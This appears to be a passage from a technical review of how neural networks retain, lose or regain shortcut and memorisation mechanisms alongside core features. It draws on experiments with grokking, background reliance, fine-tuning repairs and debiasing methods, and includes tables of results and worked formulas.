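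Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, found that the same type of network can shift from relying on the prompt to relying on its weights, or the reverse. On handwritten characters whose labels never changed, the network used the prompt first and gradually came to rely on its weights. When predicting points on a wave that changed moderately between training steps, it relied on its weights first and on the prompt later. They suggest that the easier strategy to learn appears first, and that the data determine which strategy is better in the long run.

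### Testing the conditions

The next table compares these cases with some of the persistent mechanisms from earlier sections. It includes an experiment from *To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) that separates two conditions that normally occur together in grokking. Doshi, Das and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97 and replaced 35% of the training labels with random ones. The addition rule can't produce the random labels, so the network has to memorise them to fit its training data.

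| Early mechanism | Do training examples contradict it? | Pressure against keeping it | Parts shared with the later mechanism | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised sums | No | Weight decay; less efficient than the rule | Unknown | Disappears |
| Memorised sums, 35% random labels | No | None | Few; mostly separate neurons | Stays |
| The same, with strong weight decay | No | Weight decay | Few | Disappears |
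| Four-bit parity shortcut | Yes, 10% | Probably weak | Few; mostly separate neurons | Stays |
| Moving the first auxiliary, with added counterexamples | Yes, about 17% | Unknown | Unknown | No longer found |
| In-context learning, different drawings | No | Competition for the first layer; less accurate | Second layer | Fades |
| In-context learning, identical drawings | No | No longer less accurate | Not tested | Stays |

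A mechanism can disappear even if it reduces the training loss. In Doshi and colleagues' network without regularisation, neurons with regular, wave-like weights implemented the addition rule, and the others stored the random labels. Removing the irregular neurons lowered accuracy on the random labels but left accuracy on unseen sums high. With strong weight decay, the network first fitted all the labels and then lost the memorising neurons. Its training accuracy dropped to about 65%, while its accuracy on unseen sums was close to 100%. The memorising neurons had been reducing the training loss considerably, but the weight decay penalty outweighed that reduction.

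Whether a mechanism disappears seems to depend on how its benefit compares with its rival's. In-context learning persisted once it was as accurate as the alternative. Ku and colleagues also found that when the labels in the prompt were always right, the network kept using them even though it could have memorised every character. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula likewise implies that the wait grows indefinitely as ΔL approaches zero.

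A shortcut can disappear without training examples that contradict it, and such counterexamples don't always remove it. Memorised sums disappear even though every training example supports them, while the parity shortcut survives even though 10% of the examples contradict it. Counterexamples seemed to eliminate the linear rule in Ahuja and colleagues' networks, but the hierarchical rule also had another advantage there. Counterexamples reduce a shortcut's benefit, so in the additive model a smaller penalty is enough to remove it.

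The evidence is strongest for the effect of the weight penalty, because Doshi and colleagues changed the weight decay while keeping the data the same. They also found that smaller batches, which make the gradients noisier, reduced memorisation even without explicit regularisation. Barsbey and colleagues found that larger learning rates favour core features. The form of regularisation matters too. Batch normalisation, which rescales the neurons' outputs, took away most of the memorising neurons' influence without removing them, so someone who looked only at the incoming weights would still have found them.

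Weight decay doesn't always work against the early mechanism. Varma and colleagues mention related experiments in which in-context learning faded without weight decay but remained strong with it. They suggest that in-context learning was the more efficient strategy there.

If the later mechanism depends on parts of the earlier one, those parts are likely to survive, but the earlier behaviour may still disappear. In Singh and colleagues' network, the second layer survived because both strategies used it, but the first layer stopped supporting in-context learning. Disabling the second layer would therefore damage the new strategy, as with BERT's word-matching heads.

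Sometimes the later mechanism depends on all of the earlier one. *Reason to Rote* (2025) traced how language models memorise wrong labels in reasoning tasks. The parts responsible for general reasoning appeared to be a subset of those that produce memorised answers, so the models could not easily have discarded the reasoning. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) describes a similar dependence in transformers that learn to combine facts. Models followed the same reasoning paths whether or not they had grokked, and grokking only connected memorised facts to those paths. A network must still store facts in order to combine them, but it no longer needs memorised sums once it can add.

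## What does coexistence mean when the data change?

A network that keeps a shortcut can still get every answer right when the shortcut stops predicting the answer, or even predicts the wrong one, as long as the core evidence is strong enough. The shortcut causes errors when the core evidence weakens. Tests on clear examples don't reveal these errors, and further training on data without the shortcut often doesn't prevent them.

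### Three kinds of change

A shortcut can become uninformative, for example if new pictures show waterbirds on land as often as on water. It reverses if they show most waterbirds on land. The core signal can also weaken, for example if birds are blurred or a film review uses unfamiliar wording.

In the additive model at an agreement rate of 0.9, with a core strength γ_c of 5 and a shortcut strength γ_s of 1.11, the margin is 6.11 when the cues agree and 3.89 when they disagree. Both margins are positive, so the network classifies every picture correctly whatever the mix of backgrounds. A misleading background only lowers its probability for the right answer from 99.8% to 98.0%.

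Now suppose blurring reduces the core strength to 1. The margin is 2.11 when the cues agree and −0.11 when they disagree, so the network misclassifies every picture with a misleading background. The table gives its accuracy for different mixes of backgrounds.

| Agreement rate in the new data | Clear birds | Blurred birds | Blurred birds, no shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (unchanged) | 100% | 90% | 100% |
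| 50% (uninformative) | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 10% (reversed) | 100% | 10% | 100% |

So a network can have perfect worst-group accuracy on clear pictures and still contain the shortcut. Here, the shortcut doesn't affect accuracy until the core evidence has lost 78% of its strength.

The last column overstates the benefit of removing the shortcut, because in practice some blurred landbirds may look slightly like waterbirds. If the core evidence for the right answer is −0.5, a network without the shortcut gets the picture wrong, but in a network with it, a background that agrees with the label raises the margin to 0.61. The shortcut decides the answer whenever the core evidence is between −1.11 and 1.11, which helps if backgrounds are still reliable and hurts otherwise.

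### Unusual backgrounds and unclear objects

Current vision models still depend on backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models on objects cut out of ImageNet pictures. Accuracy was about 12 to 16 points lower on plain or noisy backgrounds than on the original pictures. When they pasted the objects onto other natural backgrounds, accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower on the backgrounds least related to the object than on the most closely related ones. When they removed the object and filled in the gap, six representative models still named the right class 13.3% of the time from the background alone.

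These results don't fit the additive model perfectly. Bersch and colleagues examined which class each image patch favoured in one vision transformer. As the backgrounds became less related to the object, most of the extra errors were on pictures in which few patches favoured the right object. If the model simply added up the evidence, the background wouldn't affect how well the patches represent the object. In other errors, many patches favoured the right object but the model still gave the wrong answer. Re-ranking the model's answers by the evidence in the patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the pictures used to develop the method.

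*Salient ImageNet* (2021) added noise separately to the parts of a picture that show the object and to the parts that carry a spurious cue. Accuracy fell by similar amounts in the two cases. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious cue, corrupting such a cue did clearly more damage than corrupting at least one core feature.

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, compared the two kinds of change in 340 small networks, some trained normally and others with methods meant to reduce reliance on backgrounds. Each of ten kinds of object usually appeared on its own background. The backgrounds were colours in one dataset and scenes in the other. One test put clear objects on random backgrounds. The other kept the usual backgrounds but corrupted the objects with effects such as blur, fog and snow. Networks that did better on one test tended to do worse on the other, with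 correlations of −0.94 for the colours and −0.88 for the scenes.

The trade-off is partly built into these tests. A network that looked only at the background would score 100% on the corrupted objects, because their backgrounds always match the label. Normally trained networks scored higher on corrupted objects with coloured backgrounds (95.2%) than on ordinary test pictures (87.2%). The experiment also leaves out corrupted objects on misleading backgrounds, where the additive model predicts most of the errors. The same gap limits *Contextual fusion enhances robustness to image blurring* (2024), which found that adding background information helped a classifier recognise blurred objects in their original photographs.

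Ying and colleagues also provide evidence that a network is less easily misled by unusual backgrounds when it represents objects and scenes separately. They rotated the activations of ten normally trained networks so that the directions for objects overlapped more with those for scenes. Accuracy on random backgrounds fell by 18%, while accuracy on corrupted objects with their usual backgrounds rose by 6%.

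### Does fine-tuning remove a shortcut?

An obvious repair is to continue training on data without the shortcut. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, tested this on small photographs from ten classes. In 60% to 90% of the training pictures, they added a tiny box whose position indicated the label. They then fine-tuned the networks on 2,500 pictures without boxes. The table shows accuracy for networks trained with boxes in 60% of pictures. In the last column, the box indicates a different class from the photograph, and the score is the share of answers that match the box. A network that ignored the box would score about 10%.

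| Repair | No box | Correct box | Random box | Box on an unrelated photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Refitting the last layer | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

The fine-tuned networks contained a working core mechanism, since they correctly classified three quarters of the pictures without boxes. But they also kept the shortcut, which was usually stronger. A box in a random position reduced accuracy to 24% or less. Someone who tested these networks only on pictures without boxes would have concluded that the repair had worked.

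Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain with a linear classifier why clean data may leave a shortcut in place. If w is the vector of weights, x an example, y its label (0 or 1), η the learning rate and σ the function that turns a score into a probability, each update changes the weights by

Δw = −η(σ(w · x) − y)x.

In a linear model, each update adds a multiple of a training example to the weights w. If no example has a component along the shortcut's direction v, then w · v never changes. In a deep network, the shortcut and the core mechanism can share weights, so fine-tuning can affect the shortcut indirectly, but images without the shortcut still provide no direct training signal to unlearn it.

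This also explains why refitting the last layer did so badly here. Lubana and colleagues refit it on pictures without boxes, whereas the successful Waterbirds refits used balanced data, in which many backgrounds contradicted the label.

Fine-tuning did remove the reliance on the box when the learning rate was large, but Lubana and colleagues warn that large learning rates can also distort useful features from the earlier training. Fine-tuning also removed the reliance when every original training picture had a box, because those networks had learned nothing about the photographs and had to develop a new mechanism.

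Lubana and colleagues relate these results to the loss along the straight line between two networks' weights, θ₁ and θ₂. The points on this line are (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, with t between 0 and 1. The networks are linearly connected if the loss has no hump along this line. The researchers conjecture that two networks that are not linearly connected, even after reordering their neurons, must rely on different features. They show this for a simplified network with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger ones. Fine-tuning at small or medium learning rates usually left the network linearly connected to the original and reliant on the same shortcut.

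Their own method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, is designed to break the connection. It adds two terms to the usual loss on clean pictures. One keeps the loss high at random points on the line back to the original weights. The other brings each class's average activations on pictures with boxes closer to those on pictures without boxes. The method almost eliminated the box's influence in the experiment above. It worked less well with a hundred classes and boxes in 90% of the training pictures, where accuracy was 72.9% with a correct box and 23.2% with a random one.

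Shortcuts can also survive fine-tuning when they are natural features. Salman and colleagues trained a network to distinguish dogs from cats using pictures in which people always appeared with the dogs but never with the cats. They then fine-tuned it on pictures without people. A person in the picture still made the network favour "dog", whether they had fine-tuned every layer or only the last. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on other photographs also responded to a yellow circle, a cue for tennis balls, although the new data had no tennis-ball class.

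Data that contradict the shortcut work better, but the earlier layers may have to change too. Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some dog pictures in the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the network on data in which the square appeared equally often in every class. Fine-tuning removed the shortcut when they trained the whole network, but not when they trained only the last layer.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic about fine-tuning. They first trained a network to classify faces by gender, then fine-tuned all its layers to detect other attributes. After fine-tuning on 1,024 pictures, the network was more gender-biased than networks with less biased pretraining for only four of eleven attributes. The difference disappeared after about 512 pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. Changing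 the gender balance of the fine-tuning data also reduced bias. In one case, raising women's share of the pictures with the attribute from 20% to 30% cut the bias almost in half without reducing performance.

The two sets of results are compatible because their fine-tuning data differed. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned on pictures of both men and women, so their networks could learn how gender related to the new labels. The networks that kept the box shortcut were fine-tuned on data without boxes.

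### What each remedy assumes

Reweighting gives minority examples more influence, which helps only if there are enough of them and the network has learned the core feature or can learn it from them. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) argues that group-balancing methods still tend to miss the core feature and often lower accuracy on ordinary data. This is less of a problem for networks with suitable pretraining, since refitting on balanced data recovered the core feature well on the usual image benchmarks.

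The shortcut can be removed without damaging the core mechanism only if it relies on parts that the core mechanism doesn't need. Li and colleagues offer some evidence of such parts in a small network trained on coloured digits, with 32 neurons in its last hidden layer. When they refitted the output layer for each feature with a penalty on large weights, three neurons carried the digit and a different one carried the colour. But a neuron picked at random from the 32 would differ from those three 91% of the time, so this is weak evidence that training separates the features. In BERT, by contrast, removing the word-matching heads destroyed the model's ability to resist the shortcut.

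A milder alternative makes the classifier less sensitive to the shortcut without removing it. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) adds the most noise to the representation dimensions that correlate most strongly with the label, assuming that these carry the shortcut. The classifier then has to use the other dimensions. But if the network already represents the core feature well, the core dimensions may have the strongest correlation, and the method would suppress the core feature instead.

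Designers can also add a removable part during training. *Preventing Shortcuts in Adapter Training via Providing the Shortcuts* (2025) does this for adapters, small modules added to a pretrained image generator. A separate module supplies incidental information such as pose and expression, so the adapter is less likely to learn it. Designers discard the separate module after training. This method assumes that they know the shortcut and can isolate it.

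Retraining works best with data that contradict the shortcut, and it may be possible to make such data before the task is known. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, use the additivity of object and background in CLIP and SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind. They compared the vector for a composite picture with the sum of the vectors for its object and its background, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity averaged 0.82 in CLIP and 0.91 in SigLIP 2. In transformers of the same size trained in other ways, it ranged from 0.66 to 0.75.

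If the vectors add, averaging one object's vectors over many random backgrounds keeps the object's contribution and reduces the background's to a constant. Zaazou and Thomas train the model to produce this average for the same object on any background. A simple classifier on top of the retrained model then reached a worst-group accuracy above 90% on Waterbirds, although all its training pictures had matching backgrounds. Refitting the last layer can't achieve this without minority pictures. The method needs objects cut out of their backgrounds, but about 50 were enough to come close to its best performance.

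The averaged targets also preserve what the model has learned about objects. When Zaazou and Thomas replaced them with two arbitrary vectors, one for waterbirds and one for landbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on synthetic pictures like those in training. It fell sharply on real photographs, to 11.7% in one test.

### Training a shortcut network on purpose

Reweighting and retraining are harder when nobody has labelled the minority examples. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) find these examples by training one network for the shortcut and another for the core feature. After each pass through the data, they give more weight to the examples on which the first network has the lowest loss, mostly those where the shortcut works. They then freeze the first network and add the logarithms of its probabilities to the second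 network's scores. This pushes the second network towards the core feature, much as Liu and colleagues' overlap classifier did in their search for robust subnetworks.

The method measures how hard each example is for each network by the example's average loss during training. It first selects examples that are hard for the shortcut network, because they are probably from minority groups. If there is room, it adds examples that are easy for the shortcut network but vary in difficulty for the core network. Finally, an ordinary network trains on the selected tenth of the data. The table gives this network's worst-group accuracy on four image datasets.

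| Dataset | All the data | Random tenth | Selected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 62.2% | 91.9% |
| Coloured digits | 56.6% | 1.8% | 83.4% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 66.0% | 79.4% |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0% | 51.1% | 84.3% |

Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. The two networks are used only to select the data, and the final network contains neither. The final network may still use the background, because these tests measure accuracy on clear pictures.

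The method depends on the network learning the shortcut first. The theory behind it assumes that β_s(2λ − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature, and λ is the rate at which they agree. When λ is 0.95, the shortcut needs to be only slightly stronger than the core feature, but when λ is 0.6, it has to be more than five times as strong. The method might therefore fail on data like Qiu and colleagues' staircases, where the two features develop together.

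### When a suppressed mechanism returns

Even if a repair stops the shortcut from affecting the answers, later training may bring it back. The best evidence comes from experiments on abilities that seemed to have disappeared. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to count letters in strings, mostly the letter a, then fine-tuned them to count b. The fine-tuning strings often had exactly one more b than a. On those strings, a network could get the right answer by counting the a's, as it had already learned to do, and adding one.

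Networks that had rarely counted b's before fine-tuning used this shortcut, and their answers were wrong when the relation between the letters didn't hold. They also seemed to lose the ability to count a's. But after fine-tuning with a small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored their ability to count a's and damaged the new ability. Jain and colleagues describe the new behaviour as a thin "wrapper" around the old mechanism.

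Further training also restored the old ability to count a's. Networks that had often counted b's in their original training regained it within 100 to 1,000 steps. Those that had rarely counted b's took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a network that had first learned only to count b's.

Jain and colleagues found something similar in small models that write stories. They fine-tuned models to stop including plot twists, then trained them to include twists again. In one version, 12% of the stories contained a twist at the start of this retraining, the same as for a model that had never learned to write them. After 30 steps, the share was 56% for the retrained model and 31% for the one learning twists for the first time, so the retrained model had evidently kept some of its old ability.

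Both abilities returned through training that rewarded them directly, and neither is a shortcut that a repair has suppressed. Training would similarly reward a suppressed shortcut if later data made it useful again, but in the additive model the shortcut would return slowly. Suppose a refit reduces γ_s to 0 in a network with a core strength of 5, and training then resumes at an agreement rate of 0.9. The push on the shortcut is (2λ − 1)/(1 + e^(γ_c)) ≈ 0.005, compared with 0.4 in a network that has learned neither feature. The shortcut would therefore grow about 75 times more slowly at first than it did originally. It could return faster in a real network, where many hard examples have small margins.

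Whether a shortcut returns also depends on how it was removed. Marks and colleagues had set most of the relevant features in their classifier to zero, which is probably why it did not recover its gender shortcut when retrained. Fine-tuning may leave such features available.

### Using the shortcut safely

Removing a shortcut can also reduce accuracy. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* compares linear models with and without a spurious feature and shows that removal can help some groups and hurt others. In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, Eastwood and colleagues instead keep the shortcut and relearn how it relates to the label in each new setting. Their method needs unlabelled examples from that setting and a predictor that uses only the core feature.

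1. The core predictor gives each new example a provisional label, chosen at random according to its confidence.
2. A second classifier learns to predict these labels from the shortcut alone.
3. A formula corrects its predictions for errors in the provisional labels.
4. The method combines the two predictors' log-odds by Bayes' rule.

For the third step, let q be the probability of provisional label 1 for a given value of the shortcut. Let ε₀ and ε₁ be the accuracy of the provisional labels on examples whose true label is 0 and 1. The probability that the true label is 1 is then

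p = (q + ε₀ − 1)/(ε₀ + ε₁ − 1).

Suppose a digit's shape indicates the right label 75% of the time and, in the new setting, only 10% of red digits have label 1. Each provisional label matches the one indicated by shape with probability 0.75, so it is right with probability 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. Among red digits, the share with provisional label 1 is 0.1 × 0.625 + 0.9 × 0.375 = 0.4. The formula gives the true share of red digits with label 1, (0.4 + 0.625 − 1)/0.25 = 0.1.

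Without the correction, the method would use log-odds of −0.41 for red, too weak to outweigh shape's 1.10, so it would always follow shape and be right 75% of the time. With the correction, red has log-odds of −2.20, and accuracy rises to 90% if the other colour is equally informative. An uninformative colour would have a corrected probability of 0.5 and log-odds of zero, so it would not affect the prediction.

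The core predictor can be weak if it does better than chance, but a weaker one requires more unlabelled examples. Its relationship to the label must stay the same in the new setting, and its confidence must match its accuracy. The proof also requires the core feature and the shortcut to be independent given the label. To find a core feature whose relationship to the label is stable, Eastwood and colleagues train on data from several settings in which the shortcut's reliability differs.

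On coloured digits whose colours had reversed, ordinary training scored 27.9%, the core predictor alone 70.6% and the full method 88.1%. A network trained on labelled examples from the new setting scored 89.9%. The gains were smaller on PACS, which contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The adapted shortcut added 2 to 3 points to the core predictor's accuracy in each style. On a set of medical images, the method did no better than well-tuned alternatives.

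The method can fail if the core signal weakens but the predictor's confidence doesn't. Suppose shape is now right only 55% of the time, but the predictor's confidence is still 75%. The share of red digits with provisional label 1 becomes 0.48, and the formula gives 0.42 instead of 0.1. Shape's outdated log-odds of 1.10 then outweigh colour's −0.32, so the method is right only 55% of the time, although colour alone could be right 90% of the time.
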